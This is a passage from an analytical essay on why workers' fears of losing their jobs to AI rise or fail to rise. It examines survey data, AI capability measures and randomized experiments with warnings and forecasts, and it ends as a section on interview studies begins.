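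Workers are also more likely to make the same mistakes about AI. When a worker misjudges whether her firm will lose a client, a worker at a rival firm may make the opposite mistake, and the two partly cancel out in an average. But if almost everyone makes the same mistake about how quickly AI will improve, the average will be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and surveying more people won't correct it.

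People may be slow to notice when their jobs become less secure. Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' expectations of losing and finding jobs with machine-learning forecasts, and found that the expectations lagged behind changes in the actual risks. If AI quickly made jobs less secure, workers who had been too pessimistic in normal times could become too optimistic.

The share of American workers concerned about losing their jobs to AI rose from 5 per cent to just over 10 per cent in about a year, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), and concern rose in more than one group. Workers may have recognised a growing danger early, or they may have reacted to the same alarming news.

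Personal experience shaped the older forecasts. Campbell and colleagues found that British workers feared unemployment more if they or someone in their household had been unemployed before. Few workers have yet lost a job to AI or lived with someone who has, so most must base their estimates on things like what they have seen AI do at work or what others say it will do.

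## How expectations change as workers see AI do more of their work

American surveys broadly show that workers have become more worried about their jobs as AI has improved, and that those who use AI most are the most worried. Both findings are what we would expect if workers judge their risk by what they have seen AI do. But worry has grown more slowly than AI's abilities, and heavy users may have feared for their jobs before they started using AI.

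### Graduates account for most of the rise in worry

Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete. The share who worry stayed between 13 and 17 per cent until 2021 and has nearly doubled since.

| Year | All workers | College graduates | Workers without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15% | 8% | about 24% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
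| 2025 | 20% | – | – |
| 2026 | 27% | 29% | 25% |

Workers' fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose between 2021 and 2023, almost entirely among graduates, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. In Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), Gallup's Lydia Saad called ChatGPT "the obvious catalyst". She inferred this from the timing, but the split by education supports her. ChatGPT writes text and code, which graduates are more likely to do for a living, and a general loss of confidence would probably have worried other workers too. Gallup also found no significant change in worry about layoffs, pay, hours or benefits over those two years.

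The later increase is harder to attribute to AI. Graduates still account for most of it, judging by the 2026 figures in Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani's report on the poll, *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). But worry about being laid off for any reason has risen almost as much since 2023, from 20 to 24 per cent. The 24 per cent comes from the Russian news agency Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), which also reports that the poll covered 1,200 adults. If about 600 of them had jobs, each figure for all workers could be off by 3 or 4 percentage points. The 2025 dip in worry about technology and the rise in worry about layoffs could therefore both be chance, while the seven-point jump in worry about technology in 2026 is probably real.

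In the Boston Fed's surveys, the share of respondents worried about losing a job to AI rose from 5 per cent in December 2024 to just over 10 per cent in December 2025. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that no respondent with a doctorate or a professional degree had this worry in 2024, but 14 per cent of those with doctorates and 11 per cent of those with professional degrees did a year later. Few people have doctorates, so the 14 per cent may be only a handful of respondents. A wider measure, which also counts workers who feared lower wages or were considering other work because they couldn't adapt to AI, rose from about 11 to 18 per cent. The survey's membership rotates, so the two years cover largely different people and don't show how any one worker's views changed.

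### Worry and AI competence have not risen in step

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI competence by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

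The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

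An accountant can't judge her own risk from these figures, because a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do 12 hours of an experienced accountant's work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The experts METR timed also knew no more about each project than a new hire would.

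Workers' opinions of AI may also depend on which tasks they try. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers who gave it different tasks could therefore form opposite opinions of it.

Worry and AI competence have both risen since 2021, so they will appear related, but Gallup's four readings are too few to show whether worry follows competence closely. The 2023 and 2025 readings suggest that it doesn't. Cotra estimates that AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so they grew roughly tenfold between those two polls. Over the same period, the share of workers who were worried went from 22 to 20 per cent.

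A tenfold increase may overstate how much AI improved, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. If horizons grew tenfold to reach 2 hours 17 minutes, they started at about 14 minutes, so the growth from 14 to 30 minutes required little improvement in AI. Most workers also had little chance to notice the improvement, because only about 30 per cent used generative AI at work even in early 2025.

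A weaker job market could explain some of the worry about technology, but its timing doesn't match the changes in worry any better. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports Pew Research Center polls in which the share of adults very concerned that people who want work can't find it rose from 27 per cent in April 2023 to 42 per cent in September 2025. Worry about technology did not rise between Gallup's 2023 and 2025 polls. Over the following year, both measures rose by six or seven points. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may itself be reducing confidence in the job market. In that case, the two measures would rise together even if the job market had no effect on fear of AI.

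Americans also didn't become much more impressed by AI in 2026. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey, the share who thought AI performed better than people rose in only one area, helping students with their work, and only from 26 to 29 per cent. This is some evidence against the idea that workers became more worried because they thought AI had overtaken them. But a programmer who still rates AI below people in most areas could have changed her mind about programming.

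### Ten more hours a week, three more points of risk

Comparing workers surveyed over the same period avoids the problem of two rising trends. Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, those who used it ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years 3.2 percentage points higher on average. They compared people in the same broad occupational group and adjusted for gender, race, age and education. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2.5 to 3.9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Makridis reports a similar pattern in Gallup's data, where frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear for their jobs.

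Hours of use explain only a small part of the difference between users' and non-users' estimates. Users' average estimate was 7 points higher than non-users'. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at 0.32 points an hour accounts for about 1.6 of those points. The rest must come from something else, such as users' occupations or the views they already held.

People in the same occupational group can have very different jobs. The legal group, for example, includes both lawyers and paralegals. If paralegals use AI for more hours and are easier to replace, heavier users in the comparison will be more afraid of losing their jobs, even if nobody has learned anything from using AI.

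Careless answers could also produce a link between AI use and perceived risk. Suppose nine users each spend five hours a week with AI and put their risk at 20 per cent, while a tenth user enters 40 hours and 50 per cent without reading the questions. The best-fitting line through all ten answers rises by almost 9 percentage points for every ten extra hours a week, although the nine careful answers show no relationship.

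Hartley and colleagues also split users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half and compared what each half used AI for. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the halves are equal in size.

| Task | More fearful half using AI for it | Less fearful half using AI for it | Share of the task's users who are in the more fearful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% | 65% |
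| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% | 61% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% | 59% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% | 57% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% | 49% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% | 45% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% | 41% |

These shares are not adjusted for occupation, so the programming figure may mostly reflect that programmers are more worried than other workers. It would be better to compare programmers who use AI to write code with programmers who use it only for emails. The label "more fearful" can also mislead, because some people above the dividing line may not be very afraid. Forty per cent of users put their risk below 5 per cent, so the line is probably well below the mean of 25 per cent.

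### What workers could learn by using AI

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by using it. A manager who asks AI to tidy up a report still decides what the report should say, so she sees AI as a tool that makes her faster. A programmer who watches AI build a working feature sees it do the job she is paid for. The programmer can raise her estimate of her own risk long before anyone on her team loses a job. This would explain why workers expect much more displacement than the employment data have shown.

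Parts of the table fit this explanation poorly. Equipment maintenance has the largest share of fearful users, but someone who asks a chatbot about a broken pump still has to fix it herself. Respondents who tick boxes at random would inflate the figures for rarely chosen tasks like this one, and those who also enter random probabilities will often land in the more fearful half. But careless respondents can't explain the whole difference in writing. Even if none of them ticked writing, they would have to make up 30 per cent of the more fearful half to produce it.

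Writing is also the main part of some jobs, such as copywriting. If the explanation is right, copywriters who use AI to write should be about as worried as programmers who use it to code, even though people who use AI for writing are less worried overall.

Learning about AI doesn't have to make people more afraid. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI can do most of her work, and tests it on a difficult task. She expects an AI that good to succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a weaker one 30 per cent of the time. If it succeeds, she should raise her estimate to 43 per cent:

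(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If the AI fails the test, she should lower her estimate to about 3 per cent. Before the test, she should give it a 42 per cent chance of succeeding, so her estimates after the two possible results average out to the 20 per cent she started with (0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03 ≈ 0.20). Using AI will therefore make workers more worried on average only if it does better than they expected. That is plausible when AI is improving so quickly, but a survey that asks people only once can't show whether it happened.

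The Boston Fed's 2025 survey complicates the explanation further. Workers who had used or encountered AI rated how far they agreed that it had made them more productive. After adjusting for income, industry, education and other characteristics, *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* estimates how likely each group was to worry about losing their jobs to AI:

| "AI has made me more productive" | Share of these workers | Likely to worry about job loss | Likely to report new, unmanageable expectations at work |
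|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Workers who gained the most from AI had presumably seen it do the most, but they worried no more than those who gained nothing. Workers whose gains were in between worried the most. They probably used AI for some of their tasks without getting much more done, and may have feared falling short of what their employers now expected. If so, they had learned more about their employers' view of AI than about its abilities.

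The result for the most productive users is uncertain because they made up only six per cent of a survey of about 1,300 people. That is fewer than 80 people, of whom about five would have been worried. The result also fits part of Hartley and colleagues' explanation, since people who gain a lot from AI may be those who use it as an aid. But if heavy users are also the most productive, it is hard to see why fear should rise with hours of use.

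### Perhaps the fear came first

A programmer who hears that layoffs are coming may start using AI more to keep up with her colleagues. The survey data would look the same as if using AI had made her fear for her job.

In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) asked 2,257 employees of one organisation whether they felt that AI was adding to their tasks, reducing their control over their work, devaluing their skills or threatening their status. None of these is the same as expecting to lose a job, though feeling a threat to their status probably comes closest.

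Workers who felt their status was most at risk were slightly less likely to use AI, used it a little less often, and had been using it for less time, although none of these differences was statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that fear leads to use, and equally good evidence against the idea that use leads to fear, because either would have produced a positive correlation.

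This result deserves limited weight for three reasons. Reich and colleagues included all four threats in the same calculation, so the figure for status leaves out any fear that status shares with the other three. They also recorded how often people used AI and for how many months or years, but not how many hours a week. Finally, a worker can feel that her status is safe even when her organisation is about to cut her whole department.

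The one threat clearly associated with use was the feeling that AI was adding to people's tasks and responsibilities, which was more common among those who had used AI for longer. They may have learned this from using it, or people with growing workloads may have been the first to try it. Together, the four threats and four job characteristics explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in how often and how long people had used AI.

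Employers may cause both workers' AI use and their fear of losing their jobs. A company with falling sales, for example, might tell its staff to use AI so that it can manage with fewer of them. Hartley and colleagues guarded against this in their analysis of job postings, but they compared workers' fears with their actual hours of AI use, so pressure from employers could explain some of that relationship.

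There is only weak evidence on how common this is. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* compared industries in late 2024 and found a correlation of 0.37 between the share of firms planning to use more AI and the share of workers worried about losing their jobs to it. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 18 per cent of the time. Even a statistically significant correlation would not show that firms' plans cause the worry, since workers and employers may both be responding to what they see AI do in their industry.

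People also choose whether to use AI partly because of what they already think of it. Many workers who don't use it told Gallup in February 2026 that they preferred to work without it, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy (Sanders, 2026). Someone who considers AI unreliable may avoid it and feel that their job is safe, while someone who expects it to transform every office may use it all day and expect to lose their job. A survey could therefore find more fear among users even if using AI hadn't changed anyone's expectations.

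### Following the same workers before and after a new tool

Reich and colleagues recommend studies that begin before an employer introduces AI and continue afterwards. The most informative version would be a trial in which an employer gives a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams and gives it to the other half six months later. Before the trial, and again just before the second half get the tool, researchers would ask everyone how capable they think AI is and how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to it. The researchers would also use the software's records to measure how much each person used it.

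| Explanation | What the trial should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Workers learn what AI can replace by using it | Only the teams with the tool change their estimates much, raising them if it does their main tasks well and lowering them if it does those tasks badly |
| Threatened workers use AI more | People who gave high estimates before the trial use the tool most, and using it doesn't change their estimates |
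| Employers push AI where jobs are at risk | Estimates rise in all teams when the employer announces its plans, with little difference between teams that have the tool and teams that don't |
| Keen users hold stronger views of AI | The heaviest users already thought AI more capable before they had the tool |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the trial would show how much each matters. The trial might still underestimate learning, because people waiting for the tool will hear from colleagues what it can do.

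The trial would also have to be large. If workers' estimates vary as much as those in Hendren's survey, with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer would reduce that number, but choosing whole teams instead of individuals would raise it.

The release of a new model offers an easier test. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the estimated time horizon of the model it replaced, and programmers who already used Claude could switch to it without their employers introducing anything new. Researchers could have surveyed the same programmers shortly before and after the release, then compared those who used Claude with those who didn't. Both groups would have seen much the same news about AI, so a larger increase in fear among Claude users would have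 been good evidence that the extra fear came from using the model. Claude users may already have been more enthusiastic about AI, but that alone wouldn't make their fear rise faster over a few weeks.

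## What warnings about AI change, and why workers exempt their own jobs

Workers who never try a new AI model still hear predictions about AI from journalists, executives and economists. To test the effect of such messages, researchers have given them to randomly chosen people and compared their answers with a control group's. The messages fairly easily change what people believe about jobs in general, and sometimes change which policies they support. They have less effect on how much people worry about their own jobs, and little on whether they plan to retrain or change occupation.

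### A deadline of 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace many kinds of professionals, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while a control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work.

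Only the group given the 2060 deadline was significantly more worried than the control group, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible than nearer ones. For example, a legal clerk who had just watched ChatGPT invent a court case could easily dismiss the idea that AI would replace her within two years.

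The date may also have made no difference. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference of less than about 6 percentage points in the share who were worried could easily be chance. If the 2060 warning raised that share by 6 points and the 2026 warning by 5, only the first result would be statistically significant, although the two warnings had almost the same effect. The study's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), fits this reading. The three warnings together increased concern about technological unemployment, but shorter timelines generally didn't increase it more than longer ones.

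The warnings did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining. AI was much weaker in March 2024 than it is now, so people might take a two-year deadline more seriously today.

### A risk figure for each worker's occupation

A warning about "a wide range of professions" leaves readers to decide whether it applies to them. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) gave workers more personal information. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 to estimate the chance that automation, robots or AI would make them lose their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. A randomly chosen half then saw a figure for their own occupation beside their answer.

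Some of these people read that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. All the figures were in fact the average answers that workers in each occupation had given to the same question in May 2020, which economists at Oxford had analysed. They were also poor estimates of risk. When Golin and Rauh's own respondents answered the question two years later, the new averages for detailed occupations had a correlation of only 0.35 with the old ones. But the figures only had to surprise people for the experiment to work, and about 55 per cent of those who saw one found that it was higher than their own answer.

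Some people were told that their occupation's risk was at least 50 percentage points higher than they had estimated. This led them to favour an average income tax rate 4 points higher than they otherwise would have, and a universal basic income roughly twice as large. They also put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9 points higher. But they were no more likely to say they would retrain or switch occupation.

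That last result is surprising because workers who fear losing their jobs are normally more likely to plan a response. After adjusting for occupation, earnings, personality and other characteristics, Golin and Rauh found that workers who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on an index of intentions to unionise, retrain or switch than workers who saw no risk. If fear causes such plans, a figure 100 points higher than expected should have raised the index. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.17.

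If the correlation reflects cause and effect, the new figure moved people's estimates of their own risk by less than a fifth of the difference (0.17 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.20). Workers may have put little weight on the figure. Or the correlation may have another cause. For example, restless employees may expect to lose their jobs and have been planning to leave anyway.

### Reassuring research and alarming forecasts

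Good news can also change beliefs. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019. One group read a message that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, which cited a study of industrial robots in 17 countries. Their concern about rising unemployment in the economy was 0.15 standard deviations lower than the control group's. If concern follows a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the people who read the message were less concerned than the average person in the control group.

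The effect was modest but seems to have lasted, since a follow-up survey found no return to the earlier views. A second message, that robots shift employment from less qualified to more qualified workers, had little effect. About 90 per cent of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally, so they probably learned nothing new from this message.

The first message also changed different beliefs in different people. Those who were already pessimistic about technology became less concerned about unemployment in general, while concern about people's own prospects fell mainly among the less pessimistic. After the message, technological optimists wanted less government intervention, people with neutral views wanted slightly more, and pessimists did not change their minds about policy. Most of these differences would not show up in an average across all three groups.

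Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, gave alarming forecasts to people who mostly do knowledge work. They surveyed 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The employees worked in sales and administration, engineering, planning and specialist roles, and creative jobs. One group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14 per cent of current jobs, and another group read that the estimate was 47 per cent.

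Both figures originally estimated how much employment is exposed to automation, not how many jobs would be lost, and the 47 per cent dates from before generative AI. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents might interpret "exposed" in different ways. The experiment can therefore show how people react to a forecast, but it gave respondents a less accurate idea of what the research had found.

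People in both Japan and the United States revised their estimates of how many jobs AI would replace. Japanese workers who raised their estimates became more willing to use AI at work. Americans who raised theirs expected weaker demand for labour in the short term and less need for skill in their current jobs, but became no more willing to use AI or learn about it. These different responses to the same news suggest that a result from one country is a weak guide to how workers elsewhere will respond.

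### Why people change their minds but not their plans

Accepting a new number about the whole economy has no consequences for a survey respondent, and many people know too little about AI to dispute one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Only 24 per cent of the control group correctly chose prediction as the way large language models work.

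A reader who believes the number will worry only if she also thinks that it applies to her and that losing her job would be serious. To act, she also needs something useful to do. An accountant who accepts a 40 per cent risk still has to find an occupation that AI threatens less, pay for the training and perhaps start again on a junior salary. If she thinks AI will soon do most office work, retraining for another office job may seem a waste of money. Supporting a higher tax on robots is much easier, which may be why Golin and Rauh's respondents changed their political views but not their careers.

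People can also fail to act on their stated intentions. Battiston and colleagues showed some respondents fictional political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of real online petitions. Nearly 43 per cent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did. If intentions to join a union are equally unreliable, the 9-point rise that Golin and Rauh found would produce very few new members.

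A demonstration might persuade people more than a statistic. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In April 2026 *AI Survey France* planned to show randomly chosen workers an infographic about their occupation's exposure to AI, with examples of the tasks affected, and to ask whether AI was more of a threat or an opportunity for their job.

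Using AI for half an hour did not frighten people in Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023 they gave three office-style tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, to 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and asked the rest not to. Those who used it felt no more likely to lose their jobs to technology, and became more positive about AI. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policies. Haslberger and colleagues think that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but became concerned for others.

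### When "others, but not me" is a mistake

Many people expect AI to harm employment without expecting to lose their own jobs. More than half of the respondents in Arntz and colleagues' study thought digital technology would raise unemployment, while about a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed within five years. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

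Such answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, unemployment would rise enormously, but nine in ten workers would still be right to predict that they would keep their jobs. The periods also differ because Arntz and colleagues set no date for the rise in general unemployment. Someone who expects mass layoffs in 2040 could therefore fear for the economy but feel safe for the next five years. The researchers warn against comparing the two answers directly.

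To find a mistake, researchers would have to ask each worker about the same risk, over the same period, for herself and for a group that includes her. Suppose a firm has ten accountants, and each says the average accountant there has a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to AI within two years but puts her own chance at 10 per cent. Their estimates for themselves average 10 per cent, so they can't all be right about both themselves and the group.

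The ten accountants' answers don't show who is wrong. Perhaps five of them have a 10 per cent risk and the other five, who do more routine work, have a 30 per cent risk. The average is then 20 per cent, the first five are right about themselves, and the others have underestimated their risk by 20 points. A researcher could not tell the two groups apart, because all ten gave the same answers. Telling everyone to raise their estimate to 20 per cent would make the first five less accurate.

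Alternatively, all ten may have a 10 per cent risk, in which case each is right about herself and too pessimistic about her colleagues. This possibility deserves attention because workers usually overestimate their risk of job loss from all causes, and the average of 20 per cent in Hartley and colleagues' survey is not low. A worker can believe she is safer than her colleagues and still overestimate her own risk.

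Most of the accountants could even be right to consider themselves safer than average. If nine have a 15 per cent risk and one has a 65 per cent risk, the average is 20 per cent and nine of the ten are below it. Their answers are contradictory only if the average of their estimates for themselves differs from their estimate for the group.

### Bias, knowledge or self-defence

Goethals and Ziegelmayer interviewed employees at a range of companies and heard both versions of the belief, according to IÉSEG's *Workplace automation*. Whatever their own role, employees generally thought either that other roles were more at risk or that they were less at risk than other people in the same role. A lawyer may be right that her work is harder to automate than a cashier's, but lawyers cannot all be safer than the average lawyer, so the second belief is more suspect. These interviewees could still be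 right, because they were a small part of any occupation and the people who agree to an interview may also be the ones who keep their jobs when others don't.

One explanation is that people are generally biased in their own favour. Psychologists have found that people rate their chances of many kinds of misfortune as below average, even after learning the true average. Workers may judge their risk of losing their jobs to AI in the same way.

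Another explanation is that people know their own jobs. An accountant knows how much of her week she spends chasing missing receipts and persuading managers to cut their budgets, work that a list of tasks may leave out. Arntz and colleagues found that people's fears for their own jobs were strongly related to the characteristics of those jobs, but their views on general unemployment were not. In the United States, views on unemployment varied with politics even after the researchers adjusted for job characteristics. Left-wing respondents were about 0.2 standard deviations more concerned than right-wing ones. This suggests that people judge their own risk partly from evidence about their work, and the risk to everyone else partly from general opinions.

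Workers' detailed knowledge of their own jobs could still lead a whole workforce to misjudge its risk of being replaced. An accountant sees every difficulty in her own job but only the finished contracts from the lawyer down the corridor, so she thinks the lawyer's job is easier to automate. The lawyer thinks the same about accounting. Each reaches this view without flattering herself or avoiding an unpleasant thought.

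In *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, Ford (2026) compared heavy and light users of AI to try to distinguish between explanations for why workers exempt their own jobs. Ford used a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey that asked whether AI would have a major impact on workers generally, and on the respondent personally, over the next twenty years. Among the roughly 5,100 employed people in the analysis, 71 per cent expected a major impact on workers generally and 40 per cent expected one on themselves.

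The table shows the estimated share who expected a major impact on themselves, after Ford reweighted the light users to resemble the heavy users in age, income, industry and other characteristics.

| What the worker expected for workers generally | Light users of AI | Heavy users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| No major impact | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| A major impact | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Difference | 40 points | 50 points |

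Ford calls the difference in the last row the translation rate, since it measures how far concern about workers in general goes together with concern about oneself. The bulletin's summary gives it as about 0.41 for light users and 0.51 for heavy users. Ford attributes the higher rate among heavy users to use making the risk more vivid. Ford argues that the two rates should be equal if a fixed bias caused the gap between concern for oneself and concern for others, and that heavy users' rate should be lower if they used AI's failures to reassure themselves.

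The result is evidence against a bias that is the same for everyone, but Ford's explanation for it is less convincing. The survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 35 per cent of workers counted as heavy users because they reported using AI several times a day or more. Few of them can have been using chatbots at work that often, so most were probably thinking of things like voice assistants and online recommendations, which would have taught an accountant little about whether AI could do her job.

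Heavy users may also have had more exposed jobs, in which case more of them were right to expect an impact. Ford adjusted for industry but not occupation, and acknowledges that the data can't rule this out. "A major impact" also doesn't have to mean losing a job. When Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, using it did not make them feel more at risk.

Ford argues more persuasively that the size of the gap alone can't show how much of it is bias. Because AI will affect some jobs more than others, even workers who judged their own risk perfectly could have a translation rate well below 1. Measuring the bias would require knowing each worker's true risk, which nobody yet does.

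Goethals and Ziegelmayer offer a third explanation, that people are protecting themselves from anxiety. They borrow it from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to explain how people live normally while knowing that they will die. According to the theory, self-esteem, a stable view of the world and close relationships keep people's fear of death under control. Goethals and Ziegelmayer point out that work helps to provide all three, so a threat to people's jobs also threatens what normally keeps them calm.

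Other evidence supports the idea that most people value their jobs for more than the salary. Jacobs classified only 26 per cent of workers as motivated mainly by pay and benefits, compared with a third by the work itself, 23 per cent by the social side and 17 per cent by status.

In an experiment, Goethals and Ziegelmayer found that the threat of automation made people more anxious and lowered their self-esteem, their faith in their worldview and their trust in others. These effects soon disappeared because people convinced themselves that their own jobs could not be automated. An employee who does this may feel better but see less reason to learn new skills.

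This could help explain why Menon and Zhang's warning with the nearest deadline, 2026, didn't significantly raise worry. It may have been frightening enough that people talked themselves out of believing it, while a warning about 2060 was not. But people would respond the same way if they found 2026 implausible. The lasting effect that Arntz and colleagues found doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it came from reassuring news, which gives people nothing to defend themselves against.

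Of the three explanations, knowledge probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Workers in Hendren's data could partly foresee losing their jobs, and jobs differ in their exposure to AI. The case for self-defence depends more on an interpretation of why people's anxiety faded. Researchers could test these explanations by asking workers how likely they and their colleagues are to lose their jobs over the next two years, then recording who does. If workers who considered themselves safer than their colleagues lost their jobs just as often, they would not have had the special knowledge they thought they had.

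### Employers underestimate automation too

Employers' views of their staff offer a useful comparison because employers have less need to protect their own self-esteem when judging someone else's job. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The final sample of 1,736 came mostly from small practices, with a median of nine employees. The advisers estimated what share of the core activities in four occupations a computer could already do. Randomly chosen groups then saw how some or all of their estimates compared with figures from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

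| Occupation | Institute's figure | Respondents whose first estimate was lower | Average increase after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Almost all the respondents were tax advisers, and they gave low estimates for their clerks about as consistently as for themselves, which self-defence can't easily explain. However, their revisions hint at some resistance about their own occupation. Respondents who started with lower estimates for clerks tended to raise them more, as we would expect from people combining a new figure with their old opinion, but the size of their revisions for tax advisers had little to do with where they started.

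The institute's figures are also a debatable standard for judging these estimates. They measure the share of core tasks that a computer could do completely with current technology, giving each task equal weight. The figure for clerks is 100 per cent, so any respondent who gave a lower one is counted as underestimating what computers could do. But German practices still employ clerks and have struggled for years to find enough of them. An adviser who says that software could do 70 per cent of a clerk's work may know about the other 30 per cent from seeing it every day.

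After raising their estimates, the advisers did not change their short-run plans to hire or dismiss staff. Brüll and colleagues also checked Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies these practices posted. The advisers expected higher revenue and profits but little increase in wages, and more of them planned to train staff and adopt AI. A fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers can charge, so a practice whose clerks work faster can earn more by taking on more clients. This gives the practice a reason to keep its clerks, at least while it can find more clients.

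A more direct warning made managers in the United States and the United Kingdom less willing to adopt or promote AI. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 managers one of three videos, each about two minutes long (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). Compared with a neutral video about AI companies, a video about AI's potential to displace workers lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, which put about 58 per cent of these managers below the control group's average. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

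The managers wanted fewer people and less AI, so they were not planning to replace one with the other. The video's effect on staffing plans was larger among managers who had expected to hire more people over the next year, and none of the beliefs Merritt and colleagues measured could explain it. Perhaps the video simply made managers cautious.

The difference from the German result may come from what each group was shown. The tax advisers saw figures about tasks, while the managers watched a film that included evidence of early effects on employment. The managers also rated their intentions right after the film, and nobody checked whether they later hired fewer people. If they did, a warning about AI could keep a graduate from getting a job at a firm where AI had not taken over any of the work.

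## Expecting security because a human is needed in the role

Many knowledge workers who feel safe from AI believe their job needs a human to make decisions, deal with clients or answer for mistakes. They are often right that the work needs someone, but their employer may still need fewer people to do it than it has now.

### Programmers who expect to be "the brain"

For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people between January and April 2024: eight IT workers, eight doctors, and eight waiters and other restaurant staff. They asked each person about their present job, then about the same job in a future with AI.

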